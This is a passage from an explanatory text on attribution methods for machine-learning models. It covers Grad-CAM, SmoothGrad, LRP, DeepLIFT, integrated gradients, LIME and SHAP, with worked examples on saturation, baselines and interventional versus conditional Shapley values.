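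The sharper pictures come at a cost in faithfulness. Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge that neither method computes a true gradient, and both throw away evidence against a class. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a small example:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1)-1-\text{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

When $x_1$ is 3, raising $x_2$ from 0 to 2 lowers the output from 2 to 0. Yet both methods always give $x_2$ a score of zero, because the signal travelling back to it is negative.

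### Grad-CAM

Guided backpropagation also produces nearly the same picture whichever class it is explaining. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) found that the guided backpropagation maps for "cat" and "dog" were very similar for a photograph containing both animals. Their method stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer, where activations tend to represent larger things, such as parts of objects, but still have a position in the image.

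Each filter in that layer produces a grid of activations $A^k$, with one value $A^k_{ij}$ for each position. Grad-CAM first averages the gradient of the class score over the $Z$ positions in the grid, which gives each filter a weight for that class. It then adds up the grids using those weights:

$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L^c=\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big).$$

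Suppose one filter responds to stripes. If stronger stripes would raise the "tiger cat" score, the filter gets a positive weight and the striped areas appear bright in the map. The final ReLU removes areas that count against the class, which probably belong to other objects. The map is coarse because the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used have only 14 by 14 positions in this layer. To recover fine detail, they enlarge the map and multiply it by the guided backpropagation picture, a combination they call Guided Grad-CAM.

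Grad-CAM generalises class activation mapping, which works only on networks with a particular final layer. Other networks need changing and retraining first, which raised the classification error of one standard network, VGG-16, by about three percentage points. Grad-CAM works without changing or retraining the network. On the ImageNet localisation task, its top-5 error with VGG-16 was 46.41%, compared with 51.46% for the plain gradient and 45.14% for class activation mapping. Grad-CAM also works for outputs other than classes. When a question-answering network received a picture of a fire hydrant and a question about its colour, the map for "red" covered the red lower part and the map for "yellow" covered the yellow cap.

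Selvaraju and colleagues also used Grad-CAM to find a fault in a network they had trained to tell doctors from nurses. The training set had 250 images of each from an image search engine. The network did well on other images from the same search engine, but its accuracy on the test set was 82%. The maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the network labelled some female doctors as nurses and some male nurses as doctors. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added images of male nurses and female doctors, keeping the number of images per class the same, accuracy rose to 90%. Counting the images would have revealed the imbalance, but the maps gave evidence that it affected the network's decisions.

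### SmoothGrad

In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) asked why plain saliency maps are so grainy. They suspected that tiny changes to the image make the gradient fluctuate in ways that mean little, though they accepted that the scattered pixels might be central to the network's decision. To check, they gradually changed an image into another that a person could not tell from the original. The network classified every image along the way correctly, yet the gradient for a single pixel changed sharply.

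SmoothGrad therefore averages the maps $M_c$ of $n$ copies of the image, each with random noise added:

$$\hat M_c(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{1}^{n} M_c\big(x+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)\big).$$

Noise with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 10–20% of the image's brightness range usually gave the best pictures, and using more than about 50 copies made little difference. With 50 copies, an explanation takes 50 backward passes instead of one. Researchers can smooth most other gradient methods in the same way.

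Smilkov and colleagues judged the results by eye, because nobody knows what the correct map for a photograph is. They inspected 200 images and found SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than those from the plain gradient. Coherence is a form of plausibility, and whether the maps are also more faithful depends on whether the fluctuations are meaningless, which the paper presents as a conjecture with some supporting evidence.

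### Sensitivity and contribution

A gradient measures sensitivity, but someone asking why a model gave an answer may want to know how much each input contributed. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with two investments. Suppose the capital after ten years is

$$C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2 ,$$

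and someone invests \$100,000 in $x_1$ and \$1,000 in $x_2$. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar should go into $x_2$. But of the final \$115,000, the first investment contributed \$105,000 and the second only \$10,000.

For a weighted sum, multiplying each gradient by its input gives exactly these contributions. When applied to a neural network, this method is called gradient × input. It produces sharper pictures, though Smilkov and colleagues caution that some of the sharpness may come from the photograph itself. If black pixels have the value 0, their product is always zero, so a map for a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball.

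Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, divides up the output in a different way. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, argued that the gradient at an image has no direct relationship to the value of the score there. LRP instead starts with the score and hands it back layer by layer, keeping the total the same. Each unit $k$ shares its relevance $R_k$ among the units below in proportion to what they supplied:

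$$R_i=\sum_k \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}\,R_k ,$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ and $w_{ik}$ is its weight to unit $k$. If a unit has a relevance of 6 and two units below supplied 2 and 1 of its weighted sum, they receive 4 and 2. Practical versions add a small constant to keep the denominator away from zero. Bach and colleagues define LRP by its constraints, so many different sharing rules qualify.

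Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is closer to gradient methods than it looks. Ancona and colleagues proved that a common version of it gives the same result as gradient × input when all the network's nonlinear steps are ReLUs.

### Saturation

All these methods can fail when more evidence is present than the network needs. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, show this with a tiny network that computes

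$$f(x_1,x_2)=1-\text{ReLU}(1-x_1-x_2),$$

which equals $\min(1,\,x_1+x_2)$ for the inputs considered here. At the input (1, 1) the sum is 2 and the output is 1. Changing either input slightly leaves the output at 1, so both gradients are 0. A saliency map would therefore show that neither input matters, even though the output would be 0 without them. This is called saturation.

Gradient × input also gives zero for both inputs, and so does the common version of LRP. Adding a little noise to the inputs doesn't help, because the function is flat all around (1, 1). Setting one input to 0 doesn't help either, since the other is enough to keep the output at 1. The deconvnet and guided backpropagation also fail, because they block the negative signal that reaches the ReLU.

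Shrikumar and colleagues solved this with DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activations on the actual input with those on a reference input. With (0, 0) as the reference, the input to the ReLU falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0. DeepLIFT uses the ratio of these changes, ½, in place of the ReLU's slope at the actual input, which is 0. Each input then gets a score of 0.5, and the calculation still takes only one backward pass.

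### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues had a different solution, which keeps the true gradient but measures it in more than one place. Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input $x'$ that represents the absence of information, such as a black image. It moves in a straight line to the actual input $x$ and averages the gradients along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

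Here $F$ is the network's output and $\alpha$ is the fraction of the distance covered. In the saturation example, the line runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so the input at $\alpha$ is $(\alpha,\alpha)$ and the output is $\min(1,2\alpha)$. The gradient for each input is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so it averages 0.5. Each input rose by 1, so each score is 0.5, and the two scores add up to 1, the change in the output.

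Sundararajan and colleagues justified the method by axioms. They had found that when an attribution looked wrong in an experiment, they couldn't tell whether the network, the method or the altered test images were to blame. The main axioms are these:

- Sensitivity: if the input and baseline differ in one variable and the outputs differ, that variable gets a nonzero score. A variable that never affects the output gets zero.
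- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions.
- Completeness: the scores add up to $F(x)-F(x')$.
- Linearity: if a network's output is a weighted sum of two other networks' outputs, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Symmetry: if swapping two variables never changes the output, and they have equal values in both the input and the baseline, they get equal scores.

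Integrated gradients satisfies all of them. An earlier theorem from economics, about sharing the cost of a project among its users, shows that methods satisfying completeness, linearity, implementation invariance and the second half of sensitivity all work by following paths from the baseline to the input. The choice of path affects the scores. If $x_1$ rises from 0 to 1 before $x_2$ changes, $x_1$ gets a score of 1 and $x_2$ gets 0. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight line is the only single path that always respects symmetry.

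Averaging over several paths can also satisfy the axioms, so integrated gradients isn't the only reasonable method. The Shapley value, which the SHAP method uses, averages over every order in which the inputs could change. For the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with the input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while the Shapley value gives each input ½. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of these answers seems "somewhat subjective".

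Implementation invariance is also open to question. The function in the guided backpropagation example has an equivalent form,

$$g(x_1,x_2)=\text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1-1)-\text{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

At (3, 1), with (0, 0) as the baseline, DeepLIFT gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for the first form and 2 and −1 for the second. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both. Sundararajan and colleagues consider DeepLIFT's behaviour a defect, because training could arrive at either form by chance. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) adds that SmoothGrad passes this test and LRP fails it. But scores that satisfy the axiom can't distinguish two networks that reach the same answers by different computations, which is a drawback for anyone asking how a network works.

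In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line. Because of completeness, the user can check this approximation by adding up the scores, and use more points if the total is off by more than about 5%. Passing this check shows that the sum is accurate, but not that the explanation is good.

Sundararajan and colleagues used the method to find faults in several networks. One network sorted questions by the kind of answer they needed. The attributions showed that it sensibly relied on "how many" for numerical questions, but also treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question. In a chemistry network, atoms in the same molecule received identical scores even though they were bonded to different atoms. This led the researchers to a design flaw that had kept the network from properly combining information about atoms and their bonds.

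### Choosing a baseline

The baseline is a choice, and it can change the explanation completely. The table shows the scores from integrated gradients for the same function $\min(1,x_1+x_2)$ at the same input (1, 1), using three different baselines:

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Score for $x_1$ | Score for $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
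| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every row satisfies completeness, and each is a correct answer to a different question. The third row compares the output at (1, 1) with the output at (1, 0), and the two are equal.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that gives a score near zero and contains no signal. For photographs they used a black image, and noted that random noise would also qualify. For text they replaced each word with a list of zeros that doesn't correspond to any real word. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that users ask "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For DNA sequences they used the typical frequencies of the four bases, or averaged the results over shuffled copies of the sequence.

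A black image can be a poor baseline even for pictures. Sundararajan and colleagues used one to explain a network that grades eye disease from retinal photographs, and the attributions fell on visible lesions. But *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) describes a skin cancer classifier for which a black baseline fails. Melanomas are often dark, so $x_i-x_i'$ is close to zero across the lesion, and the method gives almost no importance to the part of the image that matters most.

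Any single-colour baseline gives pixels of its own colour zero attribution, even if they matter to the prediction. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) proposes expected gradients, which avoids this by averaging over many baselines from a dataset. The choice of dataset still affects the scores, but it is usually easier to defend than the choice of a single image.

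*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) also raises the concern that a straight path from a black baseline passes through dim images unlike any in the training data, where training has done nothing to make the gradients meaningful. A blurred copy of the photograph may be a better baseline, provided the path from it stays among images like those the network has seen.

### What one score per input leaves out

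Even with a good baseline, one number per input can't fully describe a function whose inputs interact. Ancona and colleagues considered an ideal attribution, where the scores of any group of inputs add up to the change in output when the group is removed. They proved that none of the methods they studied, including integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and LRP, can achieve this for every group unless the model behaves like a weighted sum of its inputs.

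The saturation example shows why. Removing $x_1$ alone changes nothing, so its score should be 0, and the same is true of $x_2$. But removing both lowers the output by 1, so the two scores should add up to 1. No pair of numbers can meet all three conditions. Scores of 0.5 and 0.5 divide the credit fairly, but the function $0.5x_1+0.5x_2$ would receive the same scores at (1, 1). In that function each input supplies half of the output, whereas in the saturated one either input alone produces the full output.

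Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged that their method doesn't address interactions between inputs or the logic the network uses. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers can get closer to that logic by applying the same calculations to activations inside the network and tracing how information changes from layer to layer. This use of attribution begins to overlap with mechanistic interpretability.

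## Explaining one prediction by altering the input

Gradients can't explain every model. A random forest's output changes in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. A company that keeps its model secret may let outsiders submit inputs and read the outputs, but not run a backward pass. Researchers can still explain such models by changing the input, running the model again and comparing the outputs. This treats the model as a black box, so the same program can explain a neural network, a random forest or a bank's scoring formula.

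### Covering part of an image

Zeiler and Fergus used this approach in 2013 to find out whether their network recognised objects or guessed from the surroundings. They covered part of a photograph with a grey square, recorded the probability of the correct class, then moved the square and repeated the test across the whole picture. This method is now usually called occlusion.

In the three photographs they show, the probability fell sharply when the square covered the object. One photograph contains a Pomeranian and a tennis ball. The network answered "pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but "tennis ball" when the square hid the dog's face and left the ball visible.

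The strongest activity inside a network doesn't always decide the answer. In a photograph of a car, the most active filter in the last convolutional layer responded to text on the car, while the probability of the correct class depended most on a wheel. Zeiler and Fergus also covered parts of images with the square to check their deconvnet pictures, which show what a filter responds to. When the square covered the pattern shown in the deconvnet picture, the filter's activity dropped. This is better evidence of faithfulness than a picture that looks right, although they had only a few examples.

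A photograph with a grey square in it is unlike the training data, so the square itself might cause part of the drop. Hiding one area at a time also misses redundant evidence, as in the saturation example, where the output falls only if both inputs are missing. LIME therefore removes parts of the input in many combinations.

### How LIME works

LIME stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", where "model-agnostic" means the method works on any model. Ribeiro and colleagues explain a prediction in four steps.

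1. **Divide the input into parts that a person understands.** For a text the parts are words, even if the classifier itself represents each word as a long list of numbers. For a photograph they are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. A list $z'$ of ones and zeros records which parts are present.
2. **Make altered copies and run the model on them.** LIME picks at random how many parts to keep, then which ones. It deletes the other words, or greys out the other patches, and records the model's output $f(z)$ for each altered copy $z$. Ribeiro and colleagues used 15,000 copies per explanation in their experiments.
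3. **Weight the copies by closeness.** A copy at distance $D(x,z)$ from the original input $x$ gets the weight $\pi_x(z)=\exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$. The constant $\sigma$ sets the size of the neighbourhood.
4. **Fit a simple model to the outputs.** Ribeiro and colleagues use a weighted sum, $g(z')=w\cdot z'$, with at most $K$ nonzero weights. They choose the $K$ parts with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes small weights to zero, and then fit the weights by least squares. These weights are the explanation.

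They express the whole procedure as one objective. Out of the simple models allowed, LIME looks for the $g$ that gives the smallest value of

$$\Omega(g)+\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big[f(z)-g(z')\big]^2 .$$

The second term adds up the errors over all the altered copies, so it measures how badly $g$ imitates the black box near $x$. The first term, $\Omega$, penalises complexity. When $g$ is a weighted sum, $\Omega$ is infinite if $g$ uses more than $K$ parts and zero otherwise. The objective resembles the one CORELS minimises, but here an error is a disagreement with the black box rather than with the actual outcome.

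In one example, Google's Inception network gave "electric guitar" as its top answer for a photograph of an acoustic guitar. LIME showed that the fretboard, which both kinds of guitar have, supported this wrong answer.

### A worked example

The function $\min(1,x_1+x_2)$ at (1, 1) shows what the linear fit does. Let 0 stand for "absent". There are only four combinations, so LIME could try all of them instead of sampling. With equal weights, the best fit is

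$$g(z')=0.25+0.5\,z'_1+0.5\,z'_2 .$$

The table compares it with the true output, and with a fit that uses LIME's closeness weights for $\sigma=1$ and ordinary straight-line distance.

| Inputs present | True output | Fit with equal weights | Fit with closeness weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1.25 | 1.07 |
| Only $x_1$ | 1 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Only $x_2$ | 1 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
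| **Score for each input** | | **0.50** | **0.27** |

The equal-weight fit divides the credit fairly, but it is wrong by 0.25 everywhere, including at the input being explained. Weighting samples by closeness reduces the error there but also lowers the scores, because the case where both inputs are missing now counts for less. With $\sigma=0.5$, each score drops to 0.02. A very small neighbourhood therefore gives the same result as gradients, that neither input seems to matter. The user has to choose $\sigma$, and the objective does not determine which value is right.

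### The limits that Ribeiro and colleagues state

Ribeiro and colleagues point out that some behaviour can't be explained in terms of the chosen parts. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no list of present and absent patches can explain why, because the tone covers the whole image. They also warn that a weighted sum may imitate the model poorly if the model is strongly nonlinear even close to the input. Users can check for this by measuring how well the sum matches the model on the altered copies.

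Explanations could also be slow. With 5,000 altered copies of the input, explaining a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop, but explaining one Inception prediction took about ten minutes.

"Why Should I Trust You?" tests LIME's faithfulness on logistic regressions and decision trees trained on book and DVD reviews. Each model could use at most ten words for any prediction, so the words that mattered were known. LIME found over 90% of them on average. Removing words one at a time worked much less well on the trees, where deleting a single word often doesn't change the prediction. The test shows that LIME can pick out the right words for small, readable models, but not that its weights are right or that it does as well on the large models people need it for.

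### The newsgroup classifier

LIME's best-known early success involved a classifier that seemed to work. Ribeiro and colleagues trained the classifier, a support vector machine, to tell whether a message came from an online discussion group about Christianity or one about atheism, and it classified 94% of held-out messages correctly.

"Why Should I Trust You?" used LIME to explain a prediction by a classifier trained to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. The important words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Deleting the message headers didn't solve the problem, because the classifier then relied on the names of people who posted often. The held-out messages contained the same headers and names, so testing on them couldn't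 reveal the fault.

Ribeiro and colleagues then collected 819 web pages on each subject. The original classifier was right on only 57.3% of them, barely better than guessing. A second classifier, trained after people had removed many of the misleading words, was right on 69.0%. On the original test messages, the first classifier scored 94.0% and the second 88.6%, so anyone choosing by test accuracy would have picked the one that did worse on the web pages. The researchers also asked people to choose between the two with LIME's help.

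The newsgroup case is good evidence for LIME because the word counts confirm the explanation independently. However, a single explanation can reveal a fault only if the fault affects the prediction being explained. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore added SP-LIME, which chooses a small set of predictions for a person to inspect. It favours words that matter in many predictions and avoids showing the same words repeatedly.

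### Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee (2017) objected in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that LIME's weights and penalties were heuristic choices. Their method, SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), divides credit using a rule from game theory.

One of their examples involves three men who win a dollar for each question answered correctly by the best of them. The first man gets five right, the second four and the third none, so the group wins \$5. Suppose the men join the group one at a time and each receives the amount he adds to the winnings. If the first man joins before the second, he adds \$5 and the second adds nothing. If the second man joins before the first, he adds \$4 and the first adds \$1. The third man never adds anything. Averaged over all orders, the shares are \$3, \$2 and \$0. These are the Shapley values, named after Lloyd Shapley, who proposed them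 in 1953.

To explain a prediction, Lundberg and Lee treat the input variables as players and the output as the winnings. Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the variables in the set $S$ are present, and let $M$ be the number of variables in the full set $F$. The score of variable $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

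The bracket is what variable $i$ adds to the set $S$. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the variables in $S$ come before $i$.

For $\min(1,x_1+x_2)$ at (1, 1), with 0 again standing for "absent", the two variables can be added in either order. The first one added raises the output from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing. Each variable therefore has a Shapley value of ½(1) + ½(0) = 0.5. The two values sum to 1, the actual output, whereas the equal-weight linear fit predicted 1.25.

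Some methods applied the idea to models before Lundberg and Lee. One retrained the model for every subset of variables, which is impractical with more than a few variables. Others avoided retraining by estimating the effect of a missing variable from random samples of the training data.

They also asked people recruited online to divide the \$5 among the three men, and the participants' answers matched Shapley values much better than they matched the scores from LIME or DeepLIFT. This suggests that people find the rule a plausible way to share credit, but it isn't evidence that the scores are faithful to a complicated model.

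### Three properties and a uniqueness theorem

Lundberg and Lee noticed that LIME, DeepLIFT, LRP and three earlier Shapley methods all give explanations of the same form:

$$g(z')=\phi_0+\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i z'_i .$$

The constant $\phi_0$ is the output when everything is absent, and each variable that is present adds its score. They then asked for three properties:

- Local accuracy: at the input being explained, $g$ gives the same output as the model, so the scores and $\phi_0$ add up to the prediction.
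- Missingness: a variable that is absent from the input gets a score of zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a variable adds at least as much as before, whatever else is present, its score doesn't fall.

Their theorem states that only Shapley values have all three properties, but it omits a condition it needs. Lundberg and Lee (2016), in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, had also required symmetry, meaning that two variables that always add the same amount get the same score. In 2017 they dropped symmetry as redundant, but it isn't. A rule that always adds $x_1$ before $x_2$, in every model, satisfies local accuracy, missingness and consistency, yet in the saturation example it gives $x_1$ a score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of 0. Requiring symmetry rules it out, and a 1985 theorem by the economist Peyton Young then leaves only the Shapley values.

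The theorem is therefore a good argument against methods that violate the properties, such as LIME, whose scores needn't add up to the prediction. But it doesn't specify what the output $v(S)$ should be when some variables are absent, so two people can compute Shapley values for the same prediction and get different scores if they define absence differently.

### Kernel SHAP

The exact formula needs the output for every subset of variables. With 30 variables there are more than a billion subsets. Kernel SHAP reduces the work by turning the calculation into a weighted regression like LIME's. Lundberg and Lee proved that LIME's objective gives Shapley values if there is no complexity penalty and a copy with $|z'|$ parts present has the weight

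$$\pi_{x}(z')=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)} .$$

Kernel SHAP gives infinite weight to the cases where no variables or all variables are present, so the fit must be exact there. For $\min(1,x_1+x_2)$, this fixes $\phi_0=0$ and $\phi_1+\phi_2=1$. The two cases with one variable present have equal weights, so the best fit is $\phi_1=\phi_2=0.5$. That fit predicts 0.5 when only one variable is present, although the true output is 1.

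Kernel SHAP's weights are also large for copies with very few or very many variables present. With ten variables, a copy with either one or nine present has a weight of 0.1, while a copy with five present has a weight of about 0.0014. LIME gives little weight to nearly empty copies because they are far from the input. Kernel SHAP weights them as heavily as nearly complete copies, because every order of adding variables starts with none present. SHAP is thus less local than LIME. It explains how the output got from $\phi_0$ to its present value, rather than how the model behaves near the input.

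In Lundberg and Lee's tests on two decision trees, Kernel SHAP needed fewer runs of the model than sampling random orders of the variables to reach a similar accuracy. Its results are still estimates when there are many variables. For $M$ variables, the SHAP library runs the model on $2M+2048$ altered copies of the input by default. This covers all 1,024 subsets of ten variables, but only 2,108 of the roughly one billion subsets of 30 variables. The current default also selects the top ten variables when fitting the regression.

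### Faster versions for trees

For some models, a program can compute Shapley values exactly without trying every subset. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) presents Tree SHAP, which does this for decision trees and sums of trees. For $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves, $M$ variables and a maximum depth of $D$, it reduces the number of steps from the order of $TL2^M$ to the order of $TLD^2$. With 30 variables and a depth of 6, the factor $2^{30}$, about a billion, becomes $6^2 = 36$.

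The algorithm needs less computation because the path to a leaf involves at most $D$ variables. The other variables don't affect that leaf's contribution, so the algorithm can ignore them there. The model's output is the sum of the trees' outputs, so each variable's score is the sum of its scores in the individual trees.

Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, compared this with methods that treat the trees as a black box. They estimated that a black-box method would need almost two days of processor time to produce stable scores for their data on 3,939 patients with chronic kidney disease. They also examined an earlier shortcut for trees, which follows the path a case takes and credits each variable with the change in the prediction at its split. The shortcut uses a single order of the variables instead of averaging over all orders. It gives too little credit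 to variables near the top of the tree, and it violates consistency, since a variable's score can fall when a change to the model makes the variable clearly more important.

Lundberg and colleagues also split the scores into main effects and interactions between pairs of variables. This recovers some of what a single score per input leaves out. At (1, 1), the interactions distinguish $\min(1,x_1+x_2)$ from $0.5x_1+0.5x_2$, which single scores can't do:

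| Function | Main effect of $x_1$ | Main effect of $x_2$ | Interaction, counted once for each variable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\min(1,x_1+x_2)$ | 1 | 1 | −0.5 and −0.5 | 1 |
| $0.5x_1+0.5x_2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 and 0 | 1 |

The negative interaction shows that the two inputs overlap in the first function. The tables grow quickly, however, since 30 variables have 435 pairs.

Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026) sped up the calculation further in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*. On 12 benchmark models, their method computed ordinary scores 1.06 to 10.59 times as fast as Tree SHAP on a standard processor, and pairwise interactions 3.8 to 58 times as fast. They have added it to XGBoost, a widely used library for building tree models, and the SHAP library uses XGBoost's code for some explanations of those models.

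Some people also train tree models to imitate other black boxes and then explain the trees with Tree SHAP. Rudin's objection to surrogates fully applies here, because the Shapley values are exact only for the trees.

### Two ways to leave a variable out

In the worked examples, "absent" meant 0. Setting a patient's age or blood pressure to 0 makes no sense, and most models can't run with a value missing. Lundberg and Lee instead average the model's output over the values that the absent variables might take. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) use a very small model to show how much the result depends on how this average is taken.

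The model is $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$, so its output does not depend on $x_2$. In the data, $x_2$ always equals $x_1$, and both are 0 in half the examples and 1 in the other half. The task is to explain why the output at (1, 1) is 1 when the average output is 0.5.

One option is the conditional expectation, which averages the output over the cases in the data that match the known values. If $x_2$ is known to be 1, then $x_1$ must also be 1, so the expected output is 1. The alternative treats the variables as independent and draws $x_1$ from all its values, whatever $x_2$ is. The expected output then stays at 0.5.

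| Known variables | Expected output, conditional | Expected output, independent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1=1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2=1$ | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Score for $x_1$** | **0.25** | **0.5** |
| **Score for $x_2$** | **0.25** | **0** |

With conditional expectations, whichever variable comes first raises the expected output by 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.25. If the variables are assumed independent, $x_1$ adds 0.5 in either order and $x_2$ adds nothing.

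Conditional expectations thus give half the credit to a variable that the model never uses. This doesn't violate the properties in the uniqueness theorem, because they apply to the game $v$, which may depend on a variable that the model ignores. With conditional expectations, $v$ depends on $x_2$ because learning $x_2$ changes the expected output.

Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP by conditional expectations and had used independence only as a convenient approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the independent version should be the definition. The inputs of a program cause its output, so a variable's importance should be the effect of setting that input by hand while the others keep their usual distribution. Researchers therefore call this version interventional. Setting $x_2$ by hand has no effect on the output here. Treating the inputs as separately adjustable is a claim only about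 the program, not about how age and blood pressure, say, affect each other in the world.

### What each version is good for

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the question. Interventional scores are true to the model, which is what a rejected loan applicant needs. To test this, they trained a logistic regression on records from the lending site LendingClub. For each applicant, they ranked the variables by each kind of score, then set them to their average values one at a time, starting from the top. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking.

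That result follows almost directly from the definition. For a weighted sum, the interventional score of a variable is $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, where $\beta_i$ is its weight and $\mu_i$ its average. The sum falls by exactly this amount when the variable is set to its average. The experiment still shows that an applicant who acted on the conditional ranking might waste effort on variables the model doesn't use.

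Conditional scores are true to the data. Chen and colleagues took gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a sparse regression, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Ranking genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 true genes than using interventional scores, because conditional scores also gave credit to genes that the regression had left out. A biologist choosing genes for further tests would prefer the conditional ranking. Fitting a regression that spreads weight among correlated genes also gave this benefit, even with interventional scores.

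Conditional scores can also reveal indirect influence. One model predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index wasn't an input, but it still received a conditional score because it is correlated with waist size. Someone checking a lending model for discrimination might likewise want race to receive a score, even if the bank had removed it from the inputs. But the score wouldn't prove that the model was using a stand-in for race, since race can also be correlated with legitimate inputs.

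*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out drawbacks of both versions. Conditional scores require a second model of how the variables are related, and errors in that model affect the explanation. Interventional scores require running the original model on combinations of values that may never occur, such as a person with a very large waist and a very low body mass index. The model was not trained to give sensible outputs for such combinations, but the scores average over those outputs.

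The versions agree only when the variables are independent, which is rare in practice. Other versions exist too. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes earlier work that counted four different "Shapley values" for explaining models and found that they disagree even on simple examples.

### What current software computes

Kernel SHAP in the SHAP library is interventional. It replaces an absent variable with the values that variable takes in a background dataset, which the user supplies. For large problems, the documentation suggests using a summary of the data or a single reference value, so the user again chooses a baseline.

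For trees, SHAP's default method depends on whether the user supplies background data. The default setting has been "auto" since version 0.47, which SHAP's *Release notes* date to March 2025. With background data, this setting computes interventional scores, according to the documentation for SHAP's tree explainer, which cites Janzing and colleagues as the reason for handling dependence that way. Without background data, it uses a faster method called path-dependent SHAP. When a tree splits on an absent variable, this method follows both branches and weights them by how many training cases went down each. Wettenstein and colleagues say it is the most widely used version.

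Path-dependent SHAP is neither reliably interventional nor reliably conditional. Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ agree in 80% of the training cases instead of all of them, and that each is still 1 half the time. Two trees both compute $f=x_1$. One asks only about $x_1$. The other asks about $x_2$ first and then about $x_1$ in each branch, which can happen in a random forest because each split considers only some of the variables. The scores at (1, 1) are:

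| | Score for $x_1$ | Score for $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree that asks only about $x_1$ | 0.50 | 0 |
| Path-dependent, tree that asks about $x_2$ first | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Interventional, either tree | 0.50 | 0 |
| Conditional, either tree | 0.35 | 0.15 |

In the second tree, $x_2=1$ leads to a branch where 80% of the training cases have $x_1=1$, so knowing $x_2$ raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.8. The first tree never splits on $x_2$, so its expected output stays at 0.5. The method thus gives the interventional answer for the first tree and the conditional answer for the second, although both trees compute the same function. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) proves that the method lacks implementation invariance, and gives two trees with identical outputs for which it ranks the variables differently.

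People who want conditional scores need other software. Jullum (2026) offers *shapr*, a package for R and Python that accounts for dependence between variables. He believes this gives more accurate estimates of the true Shapley values. Janzing and colleagues had warned against this kind of adjustment because they consider the interventional value to be the true one.

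## The case for explaining how a network solves a class of problems

Attribution methods explain one prediction at a time, so networks that follow different rules can get the same explanation. A bank might screen loan applicants with a tiny network. The input $x_1$ is 1 if the applicant has a steady income, $x_2$ is 1 if someone has guaranteed the loan, and an output of 1 means approval. The table shows three networks the bank might be using, with attribution scores for an applicant who has both an income and a guarantor. The baseline is (0, 0).

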